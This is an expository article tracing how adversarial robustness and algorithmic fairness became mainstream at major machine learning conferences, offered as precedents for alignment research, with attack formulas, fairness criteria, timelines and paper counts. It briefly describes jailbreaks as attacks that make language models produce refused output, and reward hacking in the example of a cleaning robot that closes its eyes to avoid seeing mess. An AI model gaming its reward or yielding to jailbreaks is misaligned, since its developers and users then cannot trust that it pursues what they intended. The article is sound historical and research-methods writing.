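# Adversarial robustness and algorithmic fairness as precedents for safety research in the main machine learning conferences

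## What the two fields study and what counts as mainstream

Adversarial robustness is the study of what happens when someone deliberately alters a model's input to make the model fail, and of how to build models that resist such attacks. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether a model's decisions affect social groups, such as races or sexes, differently, and of how to measure and correct the difference. Both were once minority concerns but now have a regular place at the main machine learning conferences. They also have their own test procedures and, outside the conferences, formal standards.

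Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and of checking that they do, has more recently begun a similar move into the main conferences. Its share of accepted papers has risen steeply since 2023, which makes the two older areas its closest precedents. It is disputed whether those precedents are encouraging. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame much of the slow progress in robustness on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers, and warn that research on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) may go the same way. The fear is of leaderboard-driven incrementalism, in which most papers seek small gains on a fixed test while the underlying problem stays unsolved. On the other hand, a shared test and many reviewers may be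 what a young field needs to catch its own mistakes.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of numbers and puts out a label, such as "cat" or "truck". A loss function L measures how bad the answer is: the larger the loss, the further the output lies from the correct label. Write x for the picture, y for its correct label and θ for the model's internal settings. The attacker looks for a small change d, the perturbation, that makes the loss as large as possible:

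maximize L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

If the model gives x + d a wrong label, x + d is an adversarial example. The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change and can be at most ε. Researchers most often use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the picture. The attacker may therefore alter every number, but none by more than ε.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an attacker may usually change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, a shift of about 3% of the range. The picture looks the same to a person, so the correct label should not change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that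 some limit is necessary, because an attacker who may move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, and no classifier can then identify what was in it.

The standard way to search for d is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would increase the loss, then moves every number one small step in the direction that increases the loss. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit, then repeats the process.

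Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each one within the limit. If a model labels nine of ten images correctly without an attack, its ordinary or "clean" accuracy is 90%. If the attacker can make it mislabel four of those nine, it still labels five of the ten correctly, and its robust accuracy is 50%. The image that the model got wrong at the start also counts as an error, since a change of zero is within the limit.

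Now a second attacker, with a better search, breaks one of the five survivors. The figure drops to 40%, although the model is the same. Any robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper bound, which a stronger attack can lower. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact value is generally intractable, and that for limits of this kind the problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time) even for single-layer networks. Mądry's group saw the effect in their own CIFAR-10 model, which they had trained to classify attacked images correctly, a method known as adversarial training. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy.

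The limit ε is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one nobody can prove a claim of robustness wrong. It recommends assuming a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including how the defense works. This follows an old principle of cryptography, that security should not rest on keeping the design secret. Scores under different threat models cannot be compared. *Physical AI*, a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, still has to explain this in October 2026.

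The 8/255 threat model does not match real attackers very well, and the field has known this for a long time. Someone who disguises a malicious program has no reason to keep the change small, as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues call the norm limit "highly limited" but defend it as an exercise, because a model that fails even against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Success under the limit does not show that a model would withstand those attackers.

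### Fairness in a loan decision

Fairness can be studied without an attacker. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. Of these applicants, 75 in group A and 50 in group B would repay a loan, including everyone the model approves. Is the model unfair?

Whether the model is fair depends on the fairness criterion, the numerical condition that its decisions must meet across groups. The model fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, because it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. But it approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group (60 of 75 in group A and 40 of 50 in group B), so it satisfies equal opportunity, the criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

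Both rules face decent objections. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people it hired carelessly do worse, and their group ends up with a bad record that it did nothing to earn. Equal opportunity avoids this by considering who would repay a loan, but repayment may reflect past injustice, such as lower wages, and a model that meets the criterion then passes that injustice on.

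The bank also can't avoid this choice by deleting race from its data. Other details about an applicant often reveal race, and a single cutoff for everybody can still affect groups unequally. Hardt and colleagues tested a single cutoff on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Among people who did not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people.

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, and choosing among them is partly a moral question. Image robustness research has largely avoided this difficulty, because researchers can rank classifiers by one number once they fix a threat model.

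### What alignment research covers

The boundaries of alignment are harder to draw. It includes training language models on human feedback, studying whether a system would accept correction or shutdown, and interpretability, which means working out from a model's internals how it reaches its outputs. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers from the broader field of AI safety, with a search that closed in November 2023, and sorted them into eight types of risk. Adversarial attacks were one type. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which includes the work on shutdown and correction. It was small partly because the sample came mainly from databases of peer-reviewed papers and left out online forums and most preprints, where much alignment work first appears.

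Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse, involve both robustness and alignment. A jailbreak is an adversarial example in the sense that a person built the input to cause a failure, and it is an alignment failure because the output goes against what the developers intended. Schwinn and colleagues use the term "adversarial alignment" for a model's ability to keep to its intended objective when someone tampers with the input.

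However, the formal definition does not fully carry over to safety research. A photograph of a truck has one correct label, but human judges can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Text has no agreed counterpart to the 8/255 limit on image perturbations, and the white-box assumption fails for the many proprietary models that researchers attack. Much of alignment also involves no attacker, since a system can pursue the wrong goal on ordinary inputs. Paper counts depend on how one classifies jailbreak research.

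### Conferences, benchmarks and the marks of a mainstream area

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most visible work at yearly conferences rather than in journals. The three largest general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A conference's main track publishes full research papers that pass peer review. Workshops are smaller meetings at the same event, each with its own theme and organizers. They usually take shorter or unfinished work and review it more lightly. A new topic can fill a workshop every year without getting many papers into the main track, so workshop and main-track papers need to be counted separately.

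A benchmark is a fixed dataset, metric and procedure for comparing methods. One example is CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a fixed list of attacks. A leaderboard publicly ranks methods by their score on a benchmark. RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard for robustness, lists each model's clean and robust accuracy, its design, whether its makers used extra training data, and where the paper appeared.

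A mainstream area, then, is a topic whose papers regularly get into the main tracks, with reviewers, benchmarks and evaluation rules of its own. An outsider can check for it by looking for these marks:

- Main tracks accept papers on the topic year after year.
- The conference lists the topic as a subject area. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, report that ICML has named trustworthy machine learning in its call for papers since 2020. Their own definition of that heading includes fairness.
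- Researchers share a benchmark, so that one group's result means something to another.
- Authors and reviewers work from agreed evaluation rules. The checklist by Carlini's group, which they wrote for both audiences, is an attempt to supply some.
- Standards bodies or lawmakers write the topic's concepts or tests into formal documents.

An area can have some of these and lack others. Fairness researchers use the same test data but don't all work toward a single target. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), for instance, uses American credit scores as its first case study, as Hardt's group did a decade earlier, but tests a different criterion.

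### Growth, scores and the original problem

An area can have all five marks and still have achieved little. Whether the area grew, whether its measured scores improved, and whether the original problem shrank are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

A field's growth can be measured by counting its accepted papers, preferably as a share of the total, because the conferences themselves have grown enormously. Leaderboards record scores, which are credible only if they hold up in independent re-tests. Judging whether the problem shrank requires evidence from outside the benchmark, and there is usually less of it.

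Robustness scores did rise. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models, and the most robust classifies 75.28% of the images correctly under attack at 8/255, up from 45.8% in 2017, though the two figures come from different sets of attacks. That model still misclassifies about one image in four, and its score does not show whether a spam filter or a malware detector is any safer, so the original motive for the research matters. Carlini and colleagues name three motives: to stop real attackers, to find rare failures that random testing would miss, and to measure how far machine perception falls short of human perception. Progress on one of these need not bring progress on the others.

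Meeting a fairness criterion can even harm the group it is meant to protect. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) simulated lending with the same credit data. When the lender had to approve black and white applicants at equal rates, which satisfies demographic parity, the black group's expected credit score fell. The simulation depends on assumptions about how loans change scores, but it is enough to show that such harm is possible.

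### What two cases can show

Two precedents can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs. One field that became mainstream and kept correcting its own errors would show that mainstream status does not always ruin a field, and one that stalled on its benchmark would show that mainstream status does not guarantee progress. Finding harm in both fields would be weak evidence that harm is the rule, because even if mainstream status harmed half of the fields that gain it, two fields picked at random would both show harm one time in four.

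Robustness and fairness rose at the same conferences during the deep learning boom, so whatever they have in common may come from the boom. They also come to mind as precedents because they reached the main tracks, while topics that never left the workshops are harder to find. Nobody can rerun the past decade with robustness kept outside the main tracks to see what would have changed.

The more useful evidence is how, in each case, a benchmark or a reviewing habit led researchers to do one thing rather than another. If that process depends on conditions that alignment research shares, the precedent carries over. Schwinn and colleagues blame robustness researchers for chasing benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, but they still recommend standardized benchmarks and community leaderboards for language models. They think image robustness research at least had clear objectives and reliable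 attacks to fall back on, which research on language models mostly lacks.

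## How adversarial examples and fairness entered the main conferences

### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on adversarial examples began with spam. Early filters often used naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up how strongly each word points to spam. Spammers soon learned to pad their emails with innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game. Each change makes the email a less effective advertisement, so the spammer looks for the least damaging set of changes that gets it through. The filter's designer works out what those changes would be and adjusts the filter in advance. In the paper's experiments, a filter adjusted this way could do much better than an ordinary one.

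Earlier work assumed that the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and asked what a spammer could learn by sending test messages and seeing which ones got through. If every word change counts equally, a spammer facing a linear classifier, such as naive Bayes, needs only a manageable number of test messages to find a disguise that changes at most twice as many words as necessary. Lowd and Meek also defended publishing attacks, arguing that nobody can fix a weakness they don't know about.

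Both papers appeared at KDD, a data mining conference. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007, and security researchers held their own yearly workshop, AISec, which reached its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, list these events to show that the field began before 2014, the starting date many deep learning papers assume. They have a stake in this claim, since they co-wrote one of the earlier papers that the 2014 date leaves out, but the record supports them. Carlini's (2018) reading list for newcomers opens with that same paper.

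*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues published in 2013 and posted as a preprint in 2017, showed that nonlinear classifiers, like linear ones, were easy to evade. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had earlier built a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version of it. They guessed that the nonlinearity made the detector robust. Biggio's group suspected that the attack had failed because it suited linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov joined them as co-authors, and together they computed the gradient, which shows how the classifier's score responds to a small change in each input, and followed it until the classifier made a mistake. Researchers now call an attack designed for the particular defense under test an adaptive attack.

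In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found a similar attack while studying how image networks represent what they see. Half of the paper is about whether individual units in a network carry meaning. For the other half, they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. Biggio and Roli recount that the group expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible. The group altered a set of ordinary photographs so slightly that they looked unchanged, and the network labeled every one an ostrich.

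They also showed that random noise did far less damage than these alterations. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, alterations with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still got 51% of them right. Many of the altered digits also fooled networks that the group had trained separately on other data, so an attacker might not need access to the network under attack.

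Szegedy's group named these inputs "adversarial examples" and published the paper in 2014 at ICLR, then in its second year. Deep networks had just become the leading method for image recognition, and many people at ICLR were building them, so this flaw affected their own work, whereas a flaw in PDF malware detectors interested mainly security researchers.

### A cheap attack and a formula

Szegedy's group solved a full optimization problem for every picture, which was too slow to be a practical way of generating new adversarial examples throughout training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster method based on its explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

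Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas others had blamed their complicated, nonlinear behaviour. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If a typical weight is 0.1 and an attacker shifts one pixel value by 0.01, the total moves by 0.001, which makes no difference. But if the picture has 10,000 pixel values and the attacker shifts each one by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the total moves by 10. High-dimensional inputs such as photographs therefore let an attacker add many tiny changes together to produce a large change in the total.

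If a network behaves roughly like this, the attacker needs only one gradient calculation:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method takes only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL for each pixel value and moves the value by the full ε in that direction. It is the one-step version of projected gradient descent and needs about as much computation as a single step of ordinary training.

That made adversarial training practical enough for anyone with a standard dataset to try. On MNIST, the attack caused an ordinarily trained network to misclassify 89.4% of the digits, and training on such attacks cut that error rate to 17.9%. The result holds only for this weak attack. Three years later, Mądry's group showed how much a multi-step search can lower the accuracy of a model trained this way.

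ICLR accepted the paper for its 2015 conference track. Three years later, it still sent some work on the topic to workshops, including *Adversarial Spheres* by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, according to the bibliography of *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022). By then researchers could also download code for the attacks instead of writing it themselves. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) documents a shared collection of this code. The report has 26 authors, eight of them at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group.

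What the field still lacked was a common statement of the goal. Defenses came with evidence that they stopped this or that attack, and nobody could tell what they guaranteed. Mądry and colleagues took a formula from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that plans for the worst case, and made it the definition of the problem. ICLR published their paper in 2018. In the notation used earlier for the attack, the formula is:

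minimize over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner part is the attacker's search for the largest loss, and the outer part is training, which adjusts θ to make this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, the program attacks each picture in a small batch with projected gradient descent, takes one ordinary training step on the attacked versions instead of the originals, and repeats this with the next batch. If the worst-case loss were almost zero, no permitted change would fool the model.

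A network's loss has many local peaks, so the attack may stop at a low one. The group tested this by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of five test images. The searches ended at different points, but the final losses were similar. The group conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better, so a model trained against projected gradient descent would also withstand other gradient-based attacks. They published their models and invited anyone to try to break them.

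The formula made papers comparable, because reviewers could ask which changes a defense allowed and what accuracy remained under a strong search. It also covered earlier work, since training on fast gradient sign attacks crudely approximates the solution to its inner part. Reviewers could not use the formula to judge whether a particular search had been thorough enough, and many published defenses later failed because their searches had not been.

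### Test fairness in the 1960s and 1970s

Machine learning researchers at first largely overlooked an older history of fairness research, which Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell reconstructed in *50 Years of Test (Un)Fairness* (2019). After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in educational and employment testing began using formulas to try to determine whether their tests treated black and white candidates fairly. Anne Cleary proposed in 1966 that a test is biased if it consistently predicts results that are too high or too low for members of one group. Others disagreed and suggested their own criteria. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that candidates who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group, which is essentially the equal opportunity criterion that Hardt's group introduced to machine learning in 2016.

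By the end of the 1970s this line of research had largely died out. Some of the researchers had shown mathematically that the criteria conflicted, and the profession never agreed on which one to use. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, this left test designers and users without a usable answer. Later research on test bias addressed the narrower problem of whether individual questions work differently for different groups.

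Test fairness faded even though it had precise formulas, available data, public attention and a major new law, which suggests that these are not enough to sustain a field. It had nothing like a yearly machine learning conference with room for hundreds of papers, but the two periods also differed in many other ways.

### Fairness returns as a machine learning problem

The revival began in the summer of 2010, when Richard Zemel and Toniann Pitassi visited Cynthia Dwork at Microsoft Research and met Omer Reingold and Moritz Hardt there. In *Learning Fair Representations*, an ICML talk about their earlier paper of the same name, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2023) recall many hours of reading philosophy and economics and a long struggle to define fairness. The five who met at Microsoft published their definition in *Fairness Through Awareness* at a theoretical computer science conference in 2012.

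Their criterion compares people instead of groups. Someone first has to define a distance between any two applicants that reflects how different they are for the task. The model then has to treat close applicants similarly. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. Linear programming, a standard method, can find the decisions that serve the lender best within that rule. The hard part is defining the distance, which Dwork's group left to society to supply and revise. This gives a bank little guidance on what to program.

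Solon Barocas, Hardt and Zemel proposed a fairness workshop for NeurIPS 2012. Their proposal listed invited speakers from law and policy, as well as Toon Calders and Dino Pedreschi, two researchers who had already studied discrimination in data mining. The workshop chair replied that the main concern was how many people would come.

Fairness nevertheless entered a main track before it had this workshop. In 2013 ICML published *Learning Fair Representations*, which turned fairness into a problem that machine learning researchers knew how to work on. In the paper's method, a program learns to replace each person's record with a code. In lending, for example, the code should keep the information needed to predict repayment but reveal as little as possible about which group the person belongs to. The lender can then train any model on the codes. The method also learns how to measure similarity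 between people, so someone no longer has to specify the measure by hand. Zemel's group tested it on public data about credit, income and hospital stays.

The workshop finally took place at NeurIPS in December 2014 as *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML). Its abstract cites a White House report on big data from earlier that year, which warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. The organizers wrote that their workshop "takes up this call".

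The data scientist Cathy O'Neil attended and described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), on her blog mathbabe. One team had created fake web users who differed only in sex, and found that Google showed the men far more advertisements for coaching toward jobs paying over $200,000. It was unclear whether Google or the advertisers had caused this. O'Neil was delighted that the workshop existed. She wrote that when she quit her job in 2011 to study such questions, she knew of nobody else who was thinking about them. Dwork's group had started in 2010, which shows how scattered the early work was.

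In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labeled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS disputed that this was the right comparison. At the end of the year, Hardt, Price and Srebro presented a fairness criterion called equal opportunity at NeurIPS, and people now tend to remember the two events together. Any reviewer could check the criterion by comparing one percentage across groups, without having to define how similar two people are.

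### A conference for fairness

The workshop ran for five years and led to a conference, FAT*, which first met at New York University's law school in February 2018. The asterisk stood for the several workshops that the conference brought together. According to a press release on the conference's site, the first meeting had more than 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. Google, Facebook Research and the MacArthur Foundation were among the funders. The conference affiliated with the ACM, the main professional society for computing, in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT after the 2020 meeting. It met in Montreal in 2026 and already has a call for papers for 2027.

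The best-known paper from the first meeting is *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but their error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Benthall writes in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ that when Buolamwini and Gebru proudly reported that some of the companies had since improved their programs, part of the audience saw a victory, while others found it hard to celebrate a more accurate tool for surveillance.

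Benthall liked the conference but thought too much of it translated ethics into mathematics, and that technical fixes could not address the social and economic causes of unfairness. He also noticed that few papers criticized the large technology companies directly, and that many studied software used by city governments instead. Two of those companies had helped pay for the event, though this alone does not show that the money influenced which papers people wrote.

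Robustness researchers had no comparable conference until the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning in 2023. Most of the field's growth took place at the main conferences, while the older security workshop continued alongside them. Fairness researchers used both their own conference and the main ones. Hardt's criterion and Zemel's method came out at NeurIPS and ICML, respectively, and fairness papers kept appearing there after 2018.

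A field with its own conference can accept work that would not fit elsewhere. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined all 224 papers from the conference's first four meetings. About 61% came from science and engineering and 30% from the humanities, social sciences and arts. A tenth dealt with law. A third used qualitative methods such as interviews, and these papers would have been hard to get past reviewers who expect an experiment on a standard dataset. The share of legal, social science and ethics papers grew over the four meetings.

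In other ways FAccT still resembled the main machine learning conferences and took much of its agenda from them. About 69% of its papers dealt with fairness, mostly with differences in outcomes between groups. Machine learning dominated the program, although the conference's stated scope did not require it. Laufer and colleagues found little work on regulation or how to enforce it. They also clustered the papers by who cites whom, and the most cited work in the cluster on fairness and machine learning was the NeurIPS paper by Hardt's group.

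Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organized for FAccT. On a five-point scale, respondents gave the conference 3.95 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how mixing disciplines affected the quality of peer review. They thought new algorithms had high intellectual merit but noticeably less effect on the world. One complained of a tendency to "incrementally improve" technologies without asking whether anyone should use them. FAccT had no central leaderboard, so a field can evidently drift toward small technical gains without one.

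Some survey respondents worried that FAccT might isolate researchers who care about social values from the rest of computer science. The survey doesn't show how common this worry was, because only 60 of the 918 people invited took part, and everyone invited had written, reviewed or organized for FAccT. It therefore largely missed researchers who stayed at NeurIPS or ICML, who would be best placed to notice any isolation.

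The early history of robustness is better evidence that separation does harm. According to Biggio and Roli, deep learning researchers rediscovered much that the security community already knew, including multi-step gradient attacks and training a substitute model to attack one that hides its gradients. Substitute models later broke a well-known defense called distillation. Security researchers had also learned from the PDF detector that surviving an attack designed for something else proves very little. Researchers at the main conferences took years to learn this, and many of their defenses were broken in the meantime. Some of that delay might have been avoided if the two groups had read each other's papers, although Biggio and Roli belong to the overlooked group and may overestimate how much.

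### Why the two areas grew

The ease of running experiments is probably the best-documented cause of the growth in robustness research. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the earlier, computationally demanding attack had made it difficult to experiment extensively, and their own method removed that obstacle. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because the 2013 attack by Biggio's group was also a simple gradient search, tested on MNIST digits, and it did not lead to a surge of research. Szegedy and Goodfellow, by contrast, attacked deep networks, which other researchers were starting to use. Fairness experiments were also easy to run, since several small public datasets were available from the start.

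A formula that reviewers could use to score papers helps to explain how each field organized itself, but not how it began. Mądry's group already described a quickly growing body of work when they proposed their formula in 2017, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers over the two years to the end of 2017. Formulas have also rarely been enough on their own. Dalvi's group had a precise one in 2004, ten years before the boom in adversarial examples, and researchers on test fairness had many.

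Public scandal mattered only for fairness, and it came too late to have started the field. Dwork's paper, the ICML paper and the first workshop all preceded the COMPAS report. The White House report is a better candidate, because the workshop's organizers named it as a reason for meeting, although Barocas, Hardt and Zemel had proposed much the same event two years earlier. News coverage may well have brought people into the field after 2016. Robustness had no such scandal, since the ostrich pictures were striking but had not harmed anyone.

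Companies funded research in both fields. The fast gradient paper came from three researchers at Google, and Dwork worked at Microsoft. But Christopher Meek was also at Microsoft in 2005, when hardly anyone followed up on attacks against spam filters. Since companies supported the research both before and after it became popular, their presence alone does not explain the change. The amount they spent might explain it, but the founding papers don't include spending figures.

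Law influenced fairness research more than robustness research. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 started the research on test fairness, and the 2012 workshop proposal aimed to give "more precise effect to existing anti-discrimination law". AI-specific laws came after both fields were established, so they cannot have caused the fields' initial growth. They may help sustain research in both, which the Civil Rights Act did not do for test fairness.

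Histories like these can rule out a cause as the trigger if it arrived too late, but they cannot measure how much it contributed afterwards. Nobody knows how large fairness research would be today if ProPublica had never investigated COMPAS, or whether reviewers would have settled on another formula if Mądry's group had not supplied one. Several of the likely causes also arrived within a few years of each other, during the deep learning boom, so their effects are hard to separate. Many of the accounts come from participants, who naturally remember their own contributions best. The closest thing to a comparison group is the earlier research on spam and test fairness, during the years when it drew little attention. It suggests that formulas and experiments that need few resources are not enough without a large research community that already cares about the systems involved.

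### Alignment research since 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was alignment research's equivalent of a founding paper. It listed five problems that a machine learning researcher could start on. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might close its eyes. The other four were avoiding harmful side effects, supervising tasks that people can't practically check in full, exploring safely, and handling unfamiliar conditions. Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided speculating about distant superintelligence and wrote in terms of rewards, training data and experiments.

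The paper circulated as a preprint, but related work soon reached the main tracks. In 2017 NeurIPS published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. Developers later used the same basic idea to train chatbots. That year's conference also hosted a workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence. ICLR hosted one on safe machine learning in 2019, and NeurIPS one on machine learning safety in 2022.

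Conferences then began to give the subject a formal place. ICLR's list of subject areas for 2024 included fairness, safety and privacy under societal considerations. The 2025 list added "alignment" to the front of that heading, and the 2026 list kept it. By 2026 AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, had a special track on AI alignment with its own call for papers. Separately from these conferences, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

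The table gives the year in which each field reached a given mark, with the number of years since its starting paper in brackets.

| Mark | Adversarial robustness | Algorithmic fairness | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting paper | 2004 | 2012 | 2016 |
| Workshop at a main conference | 2007 (3) | 2014 (2) | 2017 (1) |
| Landmark paper in a main track | 2014 (10) | 2013 (1) | 2017 (1) |
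| Widely used formula or criterion | 2018 (14) | 2016 (4) | none agreed |
| Conference of its own | 2023 (19) | 2018 (6) | 2025 (9) |
| Named in a main conference's subject areas | 2020 (16) | 2020 (8) | 2025 (9) |

For robustness and fairness, the last row refers to ICML's shared heading, "trustworthy machine learning".

The intervals depend a lot on where one starts counting. Robustness looks slow because the count starts with work on spam filters. Counted from Szegedy's paper, it took four years to get its formula and six to get a named subject area. Fairness would look far slower if counted from 1966. Alignment also has a longer history than the table shows, since people discussed the problem in books and online forums well before 2016. Deciding which papers count as landmarks is also a matter of judgment. In 2012, for example, ICML accepted a paper by Biggio and two colleagues on corrupting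 a model's training data, but it concerned a different attack.

Robustness and fairness each had a widely used formula or criterion before a main conference listed them as subject areas. Alignment research has a subject heading, workshops and a special track, but its researchers have not agreed on what a reviewer should measure. This difference holds whichever starting date is used.

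## Paper counts for robustness, fairness and safety

A subject heading shows that a conference invites papers on a topic, but not how many it accepts. To count them, Silva and Serena Oduro sorted 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract for *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026). The papers came from ten conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, three on language processing, and three on ethics, including FAccT.

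### Safety overtakes ethics

The number of accepted papers about AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share about AI ethics, which includes fairness in this count, stayed between about 5% and 7% throughout, and safety passed it in 2025.

| | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Growth in number | Growth in share |
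|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold | 13-fold |
| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold | |

As the last row shows, a topic with a constant share of papers would have almost tripled its count in these five years, and ethics grew only a little faster. The effect is larger over longer periods, when nearly any topic would appear to boom. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five did not meet in 2014.

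The ethics class also covers much more than fairness. Only 42% of its papers deal with fairness and discrimination. Another 23% deal with privacy, which accounts for almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML. There are 1,778 fairness papers, or 2.6% of all the papers the ten conferences accepted. Fairness made up about 40% of ethics research every year, so safety papers must have first outnumbered fairness papers in 2024, a year before they outnumbered ethics papers as a whole.

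### Two rounds of sorting by a language model

Silva used a language model instead of a keyword search because the keywords are ambiguous. "Alignment" can mean lining up two medical images, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term. In the first round, the model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva instructed it to keep unclear cases as ethics or safety, and 8,374 papers ended up in those two classes. In the second round, a later version of the model used a longer prompt to classify those papers' abstracts by whether ethics or safety was a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal. Removing the papers where it was a side note left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

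To test the labels, Silva ran a second company's model on samples of the same papers. The two models agreed on 98% of them about whether to keep a paper in the first round. In the second round they agreed on 85% about whether the concern was more than a side note, which is less impressive than it sounds. Both models said yes to most papers, so they would often have agreed by luck. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

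κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.89 in the first round but only 0.46 in the second. The second figure implies that the models would agree about 72% of the time by chance, and their actual agreement was 13 percentage points higher, out of a possible 28.

One of the two human authors then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed. This reader sided with the study's own model in 12 of 30 cases from the first round and 29 of 34 from the second. All 18 first-round errors were papers that the model should have dropped, and the second round could still remove them. The reader had helped to design the study and did not check papers on which the models agreed.

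The size of the rise depends heavily on the weaker second round, which removed 1.5 to 2 percentage points from safety's share every year. Without that round, the share would have increased three to four times, from roughly 2% in 2020 to roughly 8% in 2025, instead of thirteen times. The multiple is sensitive because the series starts from 34 papers, so a few dozen more or fewer in the first year change it greatly. The gain of about six percentage points is more reliable because it is nearly the same with or without the second round.

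The counts also depend heavily on the definition of safety that Silva gave the model. This definition follows the published frameworks in which leading AI developers name the dangers that would trigger extra safeguards. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper on attacking a chatbot counts as safety, while one on attacking an image classifier counts as reliability. Silva made this distinction so that ordinary gains in reliability would not count as progress on safety.

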